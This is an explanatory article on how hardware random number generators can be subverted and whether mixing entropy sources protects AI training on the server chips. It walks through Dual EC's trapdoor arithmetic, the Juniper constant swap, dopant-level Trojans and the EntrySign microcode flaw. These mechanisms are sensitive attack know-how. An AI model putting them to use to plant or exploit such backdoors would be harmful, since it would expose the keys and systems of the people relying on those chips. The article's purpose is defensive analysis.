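# Subverted Hardware Random Number Generators and the Protection of AI Training by Mixing Entropy Sources

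## Where the random numbers in an AI system come from

A hardware random number generator is a circuit that measures a physical disturbance inside a chip, usually electrical noise, and turns the measurements into bits that nobody should be able to predict. Many modern processors contain one. Cryptographic software needs these bits to make keys. Machine-learning software also needs random numbers, for example to set a neural network's initial weights and to shuffle the training data.

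The circuit is also a good place to hide tampering, because its output should look like noise. A manufacturer, or someone who has gained access to its designs, could replace that output with a sequence that looks just as random but that only they can predict. A buyer who cannot inspect the designs or the finished silicon has no direct way to rule this out. The usual remedy is to take random bits from several sources and feed them to a combiner, a function that turns them into a single value, such as XOR (which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree) or a cryptographic hash. If nobody can audit the maker of the chips on which a company trains or runs an AI system, does adding other sources of randomness restore the security that an uncompromised chip would have provided?

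Tracing the random numbers in an AI system largely means identifying which chip produces them and which chips handle them before a program uses them. At least two chips matter on a training server, the host and the accelerator. The host is the CPU with its operating system. The accelerator is the GPU or similar chip that does the heavy arithmetic under the host's control.

### Entropy, seeds and generators

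An entropy source is a physical process, together with the circuit that measures it, that yields unpredictable bits. How unpredictable they are is a matter of degree, and the usual yardstick is min-entropy, which depends only on the likeliest outcome. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the standards that many chip makers follow, and NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* gives the definition. If a source produces k possible values with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, its min-entropy in bits is

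H = −log₂(max pᵢ)

so the best single guess succeeds with probability 2^−H. A fair coin has one bit of min-entropy. A coin that always lands heads has none.

Real circuits fall in between. NIST's *Entropy Certificate #E289* lists a noise source in a Google chip at 0.76214 bits of min-entropy per one-bit sample. Since 2^−0.76214 is about 0.59, someone who always guesses the likelier value could be right about 59 times in 100. A designer who wants 128 bits of min-entropy, a common target for a key, would need 168 independent samples (128 divided by 0.76214, rounded up). Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, is about 0.98 bits for a coin with this bias, so the source looks nearly perfect by that measure. A designer who used the Shannon figure would stop at 132 samples and get only about 101 bits of min-entropy.

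Under NIST's definition, entropy also depends on what an observer knows before seeing the output. A string from a rigged chip can therefore have 128 bits of min-entropy for everyone except the person who rigged the circuit, for whom it has none. NIST's procedure for validating entropy sources assumes that the developer has made a good-faith effort to build a sound one, but that assumption is in doubt when nobody can audit the vendor.

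Most random numbers in a computer come from a generator rather than directly from an entropy source. A generator is a deterministic algorithm that stretches a short starting value, the seed, into a long stream that looks random. The same seed always gives the same stream, so anyone who knows the seed can compute the whole stream. Stretching the seed adds no entropy. A 64-bit seed allows at most 2^64 different streams, so however long the stream is, its min-entropy cannot exceed 64 bits.

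Looking random and being hard to predict are different properties. The Mersenne Twister, a popular generator for simulations, has good statistical behaviour in most respects, yet anybody who sees 624 of its outputs can calculate all the later ones. A generator is cryptographic if no feasible computation can tell its stream from true randomness. NIST's *Recommendation for RBG Constructions* (2025) puts numbers on "feasible". Against a generator with a security strength of s bits, an adversary who can perform 2^w computations (w no larger than s) should pick out the true randomness with a probability of at most

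1/2 + 2^(w−s−1) + ε

where ε is a small allowance, no more than 2^−32. With s = 128 and w = 80, the adversary gains 2^−49 plus that allowance over tossing a coin. The guarantee holds only while the seed stays secret.

Seeds sometimes leak or get copied by accident. *Random number generator enhancements for Linux 5.17 and 5.18* (Donenfeld, 2022) explains that if an operator saves a running virtual machine and starts two copies from the saved state, both copies hold the same generator key and produce the same "random" numbers. Reseeding fixes this by mixing fresh entropy into the running generator. An adversary who knew the old state but not the fresh input then knows nothing about the new state. Reseeding accomplishes nothing if the adversary can also predict the fresh input.

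### Why noise seeds a generator and seldom does more

Hardly any training programs take every random number directly from a noise circuit, though in principle they could. The first reason is speed. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, point out in their survey of randomness in machine-learning software that physical sources do not supply bits fast enough for most applications. Intel (2025) gives 800 megabytes per second as the ceiling for RDRAND, its faster random-number instruction, across all the cores of a current processor, and even those bits come from a generator inside the chip rather than directly from its noise circuit. In 2011 Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers*, measured their generator Philox at about 145 gigabytes per second on a single NVIDIA graphics card of the day. Filling a tensor (an array of numbers, the basic object in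 these programs) with a billion random 32-bit values would take at least five seconds with RDRAND and about three hundredths of a second with Philox on that card.

Raw physical noise is awkward to work with even where there is enough of it. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) lists several old complaints that still apply. A program that draws on physical noise behaves differently on each run, so its developers cannot repeat a run to check it. The circuit may fail with little visible effect on the program. The distribution of the noise can also shift with conditions that the designer does not control. A generator with a recorded seed avoids the first problem, which is a large part of its appeal to anyone debugging a training run.

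Random number generators are normally arranged in a cascade, in which a slow entropy source supplies a short seed, a fast generator expands it into a longer sequence, and the source occasionally supplies a new seed.

### From the noise circuit to the tensor

On a training server with an Intel CPU, the Linux operating system, an NVIDIA accelerator and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, a random number in a tensor can be traced back to transistor noise in the CPU. A small self-timed circuit turns the noise into a stream of raw bits. A second stage, the conditioner, uses the AES cipher to compress every 512 raw bits into 128, which concentrates the entropy and removes bias. Hardware health tests check the raw samples for patterns that do not fit Intel's mathematical model of the source. Intel designed the generator to stop issuing numbers if it fails while running, rather than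 issue poor ones.

The conditioner's output takes two paths. One seeds a cryptographic generator, also based on AES, whose output the RDRAND instruction returns. The hardware reseeds this generator after at most 511 blocks of 128 bits, so up to 1,022 consecutive 64-bit values can come from a single seed. The other path supplies the RDSEED instruction, which Intel provides for seeding software generators. This path XORs fresh entropy with the output of a generator, so each value contains new entropy. Any program on the machine may execute either instruction.

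No program, however, can obtain the value that seeds the internal generator. Intel designed it that way to keep attackers out, but this also prevents customers from checking the value. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* reports that Intel asked the firm Cryptography Research to review an earlier version of the design, and that the reviewers found it very conservative, with no concern that materially affected its security. The review is decent evidence about the design, but it does not show whether a particular chip from the production line follows that design.

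Next, the Linux operating system executes RDSEED when it boots and each time it reseeds. It hashes the result into a store called the entropy pool, along with other inputs such as the timing of hardware interrupts (signals that devices send when they need the processor to respond). Earlier versions XORed the processor's numbers into various places "sort of haphazardly", in Donenfeld's words; his changes made them one hashed input among several. The order of mixing matters if the processor has been subverted. Linux then draws a 32-byte seed from the pool for a cryptographic generator based on the ChaCha cipher, and programs read that generator's output through an interface called /dev/urandom.

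NIST classes a dedicated noise circuit as a physical source and system data, such as clock readings, as a non-physical one. It generally considers physical sources more reliable because nobody can easily quantify how unpredictable human or network activity is. That ranking seems right for hardware that works as claimed, but it is less reassuring when the vendor is suspect, because only the vendor can inspect the dedicated circuit.

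PyTorch then needs a seed. According to its *Generator* documentation, the seeding function takes a number from C++'s std::random_device or from the current time. Prabhu and colleagues traced the call for NVIDIA accelerators and found that it leads to /dev/urandom, and so to the Linux pool. The C++ standard leaves the choice of source to the compiler's library, and a library that called RDRAND directly would bypass the pool and everything mixed into it, so an assessor should check which source the machine uses. Researchers also often type in a seed by hand so that they can repeat an experiment, and then the noise circuit, subverted or not, has no influence on the numbers that follow.

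Either way, PyTorch now holds a single seed of at most 64 bits, while NIST's lowest security strength is 128 bits. However much entropy the operating system has gathered, at most 64 bits of it reach the accelerator's generator, which expands them into all the values it supplies until somebody changes the seed.

### How a counter-based generator works

That generator is Philox. Older generators work like a chain, in which each state comes from the one before:

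sₙ₊₁ = f(sₙ)

This suits an accelerator badly. It runs thousands of threads at once, and each would have to store a state of its own, which for the Mersenne Twister means about 2.5 kilobytes per thread in scarce on-chip memory. Salmon and colleagues dropped the chain. In a counter-based generator the nth output is a direct function of a key k and the number n:

xₙ = bₖ(n)

where bₖ is a scrambling function that maps each counter value to a different output. Thread 5,000 can compute its number without waiting for thread 4,999, and there is nothing to store except the key and the position. The idea is an old one in cryptography, where a block cipher run on a counter does the same thing. What Salmon and colleagues added was a scrambler cheap enough for simulations.

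PyTorch uses a version called Philox4x32-10, which takes a counter of four 32-bit words and scrambles it in ten rounds. Each round handles the words in pairs. For a pair L and R, a fixed multiplier M and a piece k of the key, it computes

L′ = low half of (R × M)

R′ = high half of (R × M) ⊕ k ⊕ L

where ⊕ is XOR. Then the pairs exchange words, the key pieces each increase by a fixed constant, and the next round begins. The designers searched for multipliers that spread a change quickly, so that flipping one bit of the counter changes each output bit about half the time. Seven rounds were enough to pass their statistical tests. The other three are a margin of safety.

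In PyTorch, the seed is the key. Half of the counter holds the thread number, and the other half holds a position in the stream, which increases by one for every four values. If the seed is 1234 and the host tells the accelerator to start at offset 8, thread 5 runs Philox with key 1234, thread number 5 and position 2 (8 divided by 4), and gets four 32-bit numbers. Any correct implementation produces the same four numbers from those inputs on any chip. The accelerator then converts these integers into the form the program requested, such as fractions between 0 and 1 or values from a bell curve, and writes them into the tensor.

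Philox is not a cryptographic generator. Salmon and Moraes state in *Random123*, the software library that contains it, that the library's generators are unsuitable for cryptography or security. Even so, each of the recommended generators went through at least 18,868 statistical tests without a failure. Philox is thus a harmless example of a generator whose output passes statistical tests even though anyone with the right 64-bit number can reproduce all of it.

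### What the accelerator adds

The accelerator's own hardware randomness is not used anywhere on the path from transistor noise to tensor. PyTorch normally keeps the seed and the offset in the host's memory, and the host passes them as ordinary arguments when it starts a computation. When a program replays a recorded sequence of operations, the accelerator instead reads the two numbers from its own memory, where PyTorch updates them before each replay. PyTorch's documentation describes this as the protocol for its built-in random operations on NVIDIA hardware, but a custom operation could work differently.

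Prabhu and colleagues found that TensorFlow also uses Philox by default and seeds it from the operating system, while JAX requires the user to supply the seed. AMD's *philox_rand.hpp Source File* defines a Philox generator for the company's hardware that likewise takes its seed and offset from the calling program.

An accelerator may still need its own random numbers, mainly for keys. According to NVIDIA, its H100 chip sets up a secure session with the host's driver and signs a report on its own state. Both depend on keys that outsiders cannot guess.

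For a buyer who distrusts a vendor, the CPU's noise circuit is therefore a greater risk to training than the accelerator's. A rigged circuit in the accelerator could expose that chip's keys, but it would not by itself make the initial weights or the order of the training data predictable, because the random numbers used for them don't come from that circuit. A rigged circuit in the CPU could make them predictable if the other inputs to the operating system's pool were weak or if the software bypassed the pool.

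The accelerator runs the Philox generator itself, so a subverted chip could replace the seed it received or change a few of the outputs before they reach the tensor. Mixing more entropy into the host's pool would not prevent either. But Philox always produces the same output for a given seed and position, so someone who had recorded the inputs could detect either change by repeating the computation on a second machine and comparing the outputs.

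## How a generator can leak secrets while its output looks random

A saboteur wants to reproduce a chip's random numbers as easily as a researcher with the seed can reproduce a Philox stream. The simplest way is to replace the noise circuit with a cipher. The Linux developer Theodore Ts'o gave an example in *random*, a note on a change to the kernel's random-number code. In his example, the chip encrypts an increasing counter with an AES key known to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also advises on American encryption standards. Ts'o thought it unlikely that Intel had been paid to do this, but added that "it's impossible for them to prove otherwise".

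AES uses a secret key to turn one 128-bit block into another. The rigged chip encrypts 1, then 2, then 3, and returns the results as random numbers. They look random to anyone without the key, but a saboteur who has it can decrypt one of them to recover the counter, then calculate every other number the chip has produced or will produce.

A better statistical test would not help. Any program that flagged this stream noticeably more often than true randomness could also tell AES output from random bits without the key, which cryptographers would count as a break of AES. They have looked for one since NIST adopted the cipher in 2001, and nobody has published a practical one. The one small exception is that the stream's blocks never repeat, because they encrypt a counter that never repeats, while truly random 128-bit blocks would start to repeat after roughly 2^64 of them. Collecting that many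 at RDRAND's maximum of 800 megabytes per second would take more than 11,000 years.

Randomness test suites are far too weak to break AES, which normally scrambles each block in at least ten rounds. The developers of *rand_aes 0.6.1*, a software library, cut this to three, and the output still passed the PractRand suite on at least 16 terabytes of data. Five rounds were enough to pass BigCrush, another demanding suite. *How do you know if an RNG is working?* (2014) points out that virtually any output from a cipher or hash will pass such tests, even when the seed was garbage.

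A saboteur doesn't need the counter. Callas (2013), in *Random number generation influenced, HW RNG*, described a chip whose maker seeds a good generator once, in the factory, and never reseeds it. The output passes the tests for the same reason, but anyone who kept a record of the seed can reproduce it.

### A trapdoor that survives inspection

The encrypted counter is risky for the saboteur because the AES key has to be inside the chip. Someone who takes a chip apart and reads the key can prove the sabotage or, worse for the saboteur, keep quiet and exploit every other chip that holds the same key.

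Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how to avoid the second problem in two papers published in 1996 and 1997. They called the subject kleptography, the study of stealing information securely and subliminally. They defined a kleptographic backdoor as a hidden change to a cryptographic device that meets several conditions. The altered device must accept the same inputs and give the same kind of outputs as an unaltered one, and only the attacker can feasibly tell the two apart by their outputs. Those outputs must contain secret information that the attacker can easily extract. Even someone who discovers the change and understands it completely must be unable to recover the secrets.

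Public-key encryption makes the last condition possible because anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The saboteur puts the public key in the device and keeps the private key. An engineer who dissects the device can find the public key but can't decrypt anything with it.

The engineer has still found evidence of tampering, but the public-key trapdoor protects the saboteur's exclusive access. The NSA calls this property NOBUS, for "nobody but us". An intelligence agency has reason to want it, since a backdoor that any rival could use would also endanger the agency's own country.

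### How Dual EC DRBG works

The best-known example is Dual EC DRBG (Dual EC for short), a published algorithm rather than a chip, which NIST standardised in 2006. Its arithmetic uses an elliptic curve, which here means a large finite set of points, each a pair of numbers (x, y) that satisfies a fixed equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get another. Adding s copies of a point Q gives a point written sQ. A computer can find sQ quickly even when s is 256 bits long. Finding s from Q and sQ is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, and there is no publicly known practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer for the curves in normal use.

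The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator's secret state is a 256-bit number s. If x(·) means "the x-coordinate of", each step computes

rᵢ = x(sᵢQ)

sᵢ₊₁ = x(sᵢP)

where rᵢ is the output and sᵢ₊₁ is the next state. The generator discards the top 16 bits of rᵢ and releases the other 240.

Now suppose that somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. They see the output r₁. Once they have filled in the missing 16 bits, the curve's equation gives them the point s₁Q, apart from a sign that makes no difference to what follows. They multiply that point by d:

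d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state, so an attacker who computes s₁P can run the algorithm forward and calculate all its future output. The 16 missing bits add little work, because there are only 65,536 possibilities and the attacker can check them against the next output.

The same thing happens with powers of whole numbers, which are easier to check by hand. Suppose we keep only remainders after division by 23. If Q is 5 and the secret d is 3, then P is 5³, which leaves 10. From state 7, the generator outputs 5⁷, which leaves 17, and its next state is 10⁷, which leaves 14. The saboteur sees only the 17, cubes it, and also gets 14. Anyone could find d by trial and error here, but a 256-bit curve has far too many candidates to try.

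Dual EC therefore has the kleptographic property. P and Q appear in the standard and in every copy of the software, but d does not. A mathematician studying the algorithm can tell that some d must exist but cannot calculate it. Whoever chose the points could have picked d first and computed matching points from it. They could also have chosen Q by a public procedure that left everyone, including themselves, ignorant of d, and the published numbers would look the same.

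To use d, an attacker has to see some of the generator's output. Internet protocols make this possible because a server sends some of its random numbers unencrypted and uses others as secret keys. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe experiments that they and seven co-workers ran on TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. The real d is not publicly known, so the team substituted their own points, for which they knew d, in several widely used software libraries. Wherever a library actually used Dual EC for TLS, someone with d could recover the connection's keys. On a cluster of 16 processors, this took at most about three seconds for one version of BSAFE, a library sold by RSA Security, and about an hour for another. The hardest case in Microsoft's library took just over three hours.

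### How a suspect generator became a standard

The NSA supplied Dual EC and first took it to ANSI and ISO, the American and international standards bodies. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) argue that this kept it away from academic cryptographers, because few universities could afford ANSI membership and ISO admits only national bodies. NIST drew on the ANSI work for its own standard.

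In October 2004, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop that summer, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. That private key is what an attacker would need. Johnson added that the designers could have generated Q another way, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. Ten years later, Kelsey wrote that he had not seen at the time why this mattered.

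The patents documented in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* show that the Canadian company Certicom knew of the backdoor by 2005 and tried to patent both its use and ways of avoiding it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the ANSI group in the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and needed them so that its existing devices could be certified. As a compromise, NIST added an appendix on generating one's own points, but the text advised against doing so, and products that used other points could not be certified.

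Kostyuk and Landau note that NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the algorithm, and found no evidence of it, when it should have asked whether anyone could have. Finding no evidence does not rule out a kleptographic backdoor, because a corrupted pair of points leaves none in the algorithm.

Dual EC's output was also biased, as Kristian Gjøsteen, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko, showed in 2006. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, describes a version of this result in which an outsider needs a single output and about 65,000 steps to tell it from true randomness with an advantage of about one in a hundred. This defect is no sign of a backdoor, because the bias arises from releasing too many bits of each x-coordinate and would be there even if nobody knew d. Discarding many more bits would have reduced the bias and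 also closed the backdoor, because the attacker would have had too many missing bits to guess. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without that change.

In August 2007 Ferguson and a Microsoft colleague, Dan Shumow, explained the possible backdoor in a short public talk. NIST kept the algorithm, writing that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. NIST had also revised the standard that March. In the 2006 version a user could mix additional input into the state, which often stopped the attack when the attacker had seen only one block of output. The revision added a state update at the end of each request, which again let an attacker use d after seeing one block, although they still had to guess any additional input. The official purpose was to protect recent outputs if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler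 and faster change would have done this without repairing the backdoor.

By the end of 2007 most academic cryptographers saw little reason for anyone to use Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than its competitors and had a suspected backdoor. Yet dozens of commercial libraries offered it, and RSA's BSAFE used it by default. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within days NIST reopened the standard for comment. Later that month it advised against using Dual EC, and in April 2014 it removed the algorithm. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

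Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation for Dual EC in 2014. He said the agency wanted it for its own equipment, expected nobody else to choose anything so ugly and slow, and was happy for other users to pick their own points. That is hard to reconcile with the certification rule, the reported payment to RSA or Johnson's email. Still, nobody has published d or shown that the NSA holds it. The case against Dual EC is strong, but it rests on documents and human behaviour, with no evidence from the generator's output.

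### Juniper and the changed constant

Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, adopted Dual EC in October 2008 for ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites. Juniper claimed two protections: it used its own point Q instead of the NSA's, and it passed Dual EC's output through another generator, X9.31, so that no raw output would leave the device.

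Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened from dozens of versions of the software. Two routines shared a loop counter, so in the default configuration ScreenOS always skipped X9.31 and sent out raw Dual EC output. When a NetScreen device sets up a connection, it reveals random values, which the same release lengthened from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes to make the Dual EC attack practical. Anybody who knew the d for Juniper's Q could therefore have decrypted customers' traffic, and Juniper has never explained how it generated Q.

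In 2012, an unknown party got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder also updated the expected answer in the device's self-test, so the test still passed. Little else needed to change, because the code already contained the other parts the attack required. Official releases contained the intruder's constant until December 2015, when Juniper announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code. To confirm what such an intruder could do, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a point whose d they knew, and decrypted VPN connections from recorded traffic alone.

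For three years neither Juniper nor its customers noticed the new constant. No measurement of the output could have revealed it, because the numbers looked exactly as random as before. Someone had to read the code to find it. There had been earlier chances to find the underlying fault, such as when an accredited laboratory certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its generator without noticing that X9.31 never ran. Juniper's remedy was in both the design and the code, but nobody could tell from outside that the device skipped it. A company that relies on mixing to protect its AI systems could likewise fail to notice that the mixing never happens.

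### What a backdoor must contain

Dual EC was slow and slightly biased, but Dodis and colleagues showed that a backdoored generator can be free of this bias. They did so by proving that backdoored generators exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts (the encrypted messages) look like random bits. Cryptographers already have encryption schemes of that kind.

A backdoored generator can be used to encrypt messages. Suppose Alice has such a generator and only Bob holds its private key. She can send Bob a secret bit by transmitting the generator's output for a 1 and truly random bits for a 0. Bob can tell them apart with the private key, but an eavesdropper cannot. An encryption scheme can also be used to build a backdoored generator if its ciphertexts look random. The generator outputs a ciphertext, and the holder of the private key can decrypt it to learn what the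 generator will output next.

A feasible test that detected such a generator from its output alone would also break the public-key encryption scheme behind it. This is the same argument as for AES and the encrypted counter, with the public-key scheme in place of AES.

The theorem is more encouraging for anyone who can read the generator's design. Cryptographers do not know how to build public-key encryption from symmetric components alone, such as ordinary ciphers and hashes (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016, *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators*). A generator that uses only these components is therefore less likely to contain a kleptographic backdoor. Dodis and colleagues give this as the reason nobody has reported such a generator with a backdoor in the wild. Elliptic-curve arithmetic can be used to build public-key encryption, so its presence in a random number generator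 deserves an explanation.

Intel's documented generator uses AES and no public-key arithmetic, so its published design is reassuring by this standard. But the theorem assumes that the design is public and that the chip follows it. An encrypted counter also uses only AES. The theorem does not cover it because the saboteur's key is in the chip, where an inspector could read it, but a buyer who cannot inspect the chip is still exposed. Hashing the output is not a sufficient defense, because Dodis and colleagues showed that a saboteur who knows the hash function in advance can design the generator to get around it.

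With Dual EC, the holder of d can calculate future outputs but not past ones. Later backdoors could recover both. A design by Dodis and colleagues did so only about a quarter of the time, and it gave up forward security, the property that someone who steals a generator's current state still cannot work out its earlier outputs. Degabriele and colleagues then proved that a forward-secure generator can still have a backdoor to its past outputs, which many cryptographers would have guessed was impossible. In their designs, the saboteur needs a single output to recover the initial state, and with it every output before and after, with certainty. If a server's generator had such a backdoor, one random value sent over the network today could expose a key that the server made last month from the same starting state. Degabriele and colleagues also found that some backdoors can recover outputs from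 before the generator was refreshed with new entropy, although the size of the generator's state limits how far back they can go.

### A weakened generator in silicon

In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, asked whether someone at a chip factory could weaken a hardware generator without leaving visible traces. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. The usual worry is that a saboteur adds circuits, which an inspector could find by photographing the chip layer by layer and comparing the pictures with the design. Without adding circuits or changing the wiring, Becker and colleagues altered the dopants, the impurities that give each region of a transistor its electrical behaviour, so that selected transistors gave a constant value.

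They targeted a generator modelled on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, an earlier version of the design that feeds RDRAND. Its final stage, an AES-based generator that Intel calls the rate matcher, holds 256 bits of state and returns 128-bit random numbers. In an unmodified chip, the chance of guessing one of these numbers is 2^−128. The Trojan fixed all but n bits of the state at constant values known to the saboteur, who could choose n. This raised the chance of a correct guess to 2^−n. With n = 32, there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.

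The altered generator still passed NIST's statistical test suite at n = 32, because AES scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that the outputs look unrelated even when the inputs differ in only a few bits.

It also passed the chip's built-in self-test, which feeds fixed data through the circuit and compares a checksum of the result with a stored value. Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) explain in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* that the checksum is only 32 bits long, so many different circuits produce the same one. A saboteur who knows the test data can therefore search for constants that give the correct checksum. The self-test works well against accidental faults, which are unlikely to produce the correct checksum. It was also the only functional test available for this generator, because Intel gives no one access to the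 internal state.

Physical inspection could in principle find the change, but it would be expensive. Dubrova and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality images of the layer that reveals dopants cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer. Inspection also destroys the chip, so a buyer could examine only a few and would have to trust the rest. Measuring the chip's power consumption would not reveal the Trojan, which alters too few transistors to make a visible difference.

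The Trojan is cruder than a kleptographic backdoor because it has no private key, so anybody who learned the constants could exploit it. It is also easier to detect than the test results suggest, because the NIST suite does not look for repeats of whole 128-bit outputs. With n = 32 the generator can produce at most 2^32 different 128-bit numbers, so somebody who checked whole outputs for duplicates should expect to find one after about 80,000 outputs, a little over a megabyte of data. A generator without the Trojan would not repeat an output in any sample that a tester could collect.

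Becker and colleagues carried out a design study, and nobody has shown that any chip in the field was altered in this way. They said in their presentation that no real hardware Trojan had yet been found and that all known examples came from academia. Two years later, Dubrova and colleagues described the suspicions about the generators in some commercial processors as unconfirmed. Becker and colleagues thought that the main practical obstacle for an outside saboteur would be reverse-engineering the design and learning the test procedure, but a vendor subverting its own chip would already know both.

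## Deciding what the compromised chip is assumed to do

A vendor that can hide a Trojan like Becker's in a noise circuit also designs the rest of the chip, so a buyer has to decide how much of the rest to distrust. Whether mixing works depends almost entirely on which parts are compromised. One good independent source fully compensates for a bad noise circuit if the rest of the chip is sound, but adding even many good sources may not help if the compromised chip also does the mixing.

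### Four access levels

At level 1, an adversary can predict the chip's output, but the chip does nothing else wrong. Suppose the maker of a randomness device plugged into a server's USB port knows that its next four bits will be 1011. The server XORs them with 0110 from a second source and gets 1101. To predict that result, the maker would have to guess the second source's bits, and knowing the device's bits doesn't help. If the second source has k bits of min-entropy and is independent of the device, the mixture also has at least k bits.

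At level 2, the chip can also read the other sources before it produces its own number. If the USB device could read the 0110 first, a maker who wanted the result to be 1111 could have the device return 1001. This would cancel the second source's contribution even if that source were perfect. In *Prototyping an RDRAND Backdoor in Bochs*, Hornby tested the common belief that Linux was safe from a malicious RDRAND because it mixed in other sources. On a simulated processor with a rigged RDRAND, Hornby crippled the output of /dev/urandom despite the mixing. Hornby did not claim that any real chip behaves this way.

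Linux has since switched to hashing its inputs, and a chip cannot cancel an input to a hash. It would have to use grinding, trying many candidate inputs and submitting the one that gives a preferred output, which gives it much less control. Mixing can therefore work at level 2, but this depends on the combiner and the order in which the sources contribute.

At level 3, the chip also performs the mixing, as a CPU does when it runs the Linux code that hashes the entropy pool. A hostile CPU could ignore every input and return a seed that its maker chose, so it would not need to cancel anything or grind, and adding more sources would not help. The owner would have to move the mixing to a chip from another vendor, or check the result there.

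At level 4, the chip also runs the computation that uses the result. An accelerator could swap the seed before running Philox, or leave the random numbers alone and change the model. Very small changes can do great damage. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes work at the University of Toronto in which flipping one bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An attacker with that much control has little use for predictable random numbers. The owner's main defense is replay, which means rerunning part of the recorded computation on other hardware and comparing the results.

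### Which chip belongs at which level

A separate randomness device usually belongs at level 1 if it only sends bits over a simple connection. A card in a server expansion slot may be able to read the host's memory directly. Unless the host blocks this, the card belongs at level 2 or higher.

An assessor should place a wholly hostile CPU at level 4, because the CPU controls the accelerator and handles every step from supplying RDRAND output to handing over the finished seed. If someone has rigged only the noise circuit and the rest of the CPU works as documented, the CPU is at level 1.

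The accelerator does not fit the scale neatly because it runs the training computation but normally takes no part in gathering or mixing entropy. For decisions about mixing, it belongs at level 4, because a compromised accelerator can misuse a seed however well it was mixed.

Buyers of the same server can therefore need different defenses. A buyer who distrusts only the CPU's noise circuit can solve the problem by adding a second entropy source. That doesn't help if the buyer distrusts only the accelerator, in which case the money should go to replay.

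The boundary between accelerator and host can also be breached. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that used memory errors in an NVIDIA workstation card to gain full control of the host. The card's error correction did not prevent it. The attacker in that case was someone running programs on the card, not its manufacturer, but the result still makes it risky to assume that a compromised accelerator cannot reach the host's entropy pool.

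### EntrySign and the number 4

Manufacturers can change how a CPU behaves after they have sold it by updating its microcode, a low-level program inside the processor that controls how it carries out instructions. They issue these updates to correct faults. Chen and Ahn (2014), in *Security Analysis of x86 Processor Microcode*, concluded that a malicious update could add instructions or change existing ones, including those that speed up cryptography. Modern CPUs carry out the RDRAND instruction through microcode, according to Wang, Nikolaev and Ravindran (2025), in *reInstruct*.

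Processors guard against this by checking that the manufacturer has signed each update. In 2024 five researchers at Google found a way to defeat the check on AMD's Zen processors, and they named the flaw EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces Google's advisory, which states that the team could make arbitrary patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4 chips. Their demonstration patch made RDRAND always return 4.

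To load a patch, an attacker needed administrator control of the physical machine, from outside any virtual machine. The company operating the server could have done this, as could an intruder who had taken over the server's operating system, but a customer renting a virtual machine could not. Both can already tamper with ordinary programs, but AMD's SEV-SNP feature encrypts a customer's virtual machine to protect it even from the server's operator. Malicious microcode could break that protection, and AMD rated the flaw as high severity.

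Correctly written software would have rejected the 4. Each time RDRAND runs, the processor sets a bit called the carry flag to 1 if the number is valid and 0 if it is not. Programs are supposed to check the flag and discard the number if the flag is 0. Google's patch set the flag to 0 so that nobody could use the published demonstration against correctly written programs.

The flag was a precaution by the researchers. It is little evidence of how well software would cope with a hostile patch, because the processor sets the flag and the researchers could change how the processor behaved. Accidental faults in the related RDSEED instruction have also produced bad values with the flag set to 1. Checking the flag protects a program from a generator that reports its failure, but not from a processor that reports a bad number as good.

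The cause was a poor choice of algorithm. AMD's check needed a cryptographic hash, which makes it infeasible to find two different inputs with the same result. According to the researchers, as quoted by Solar Designer, AMD instead used a message authentication code, which isn't guaranteed to have this property against someone who knows its key. Every Zen processor had to contain the same key, so a key extracted from one chip worked on all the others that shared it. For the saboteur, the encrypted-counter generator has the same weakness.

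AMD replaced the check with one built on a secure hash. It also updated a security processor inside the chip so the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load a tampered patch. The owner of a protected virtual machine can confirm the fix from a signed report on the host's state.

Google told AMD about the flaw in September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix that December. The public was meant to learn of it later, but in January 2025 people noticed a mention of it in the notes for an ASUS motherboard update. ASUS soon deleted the mention. Google and AMD published the advisory on February 3, and the researchers released the details in March. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April.

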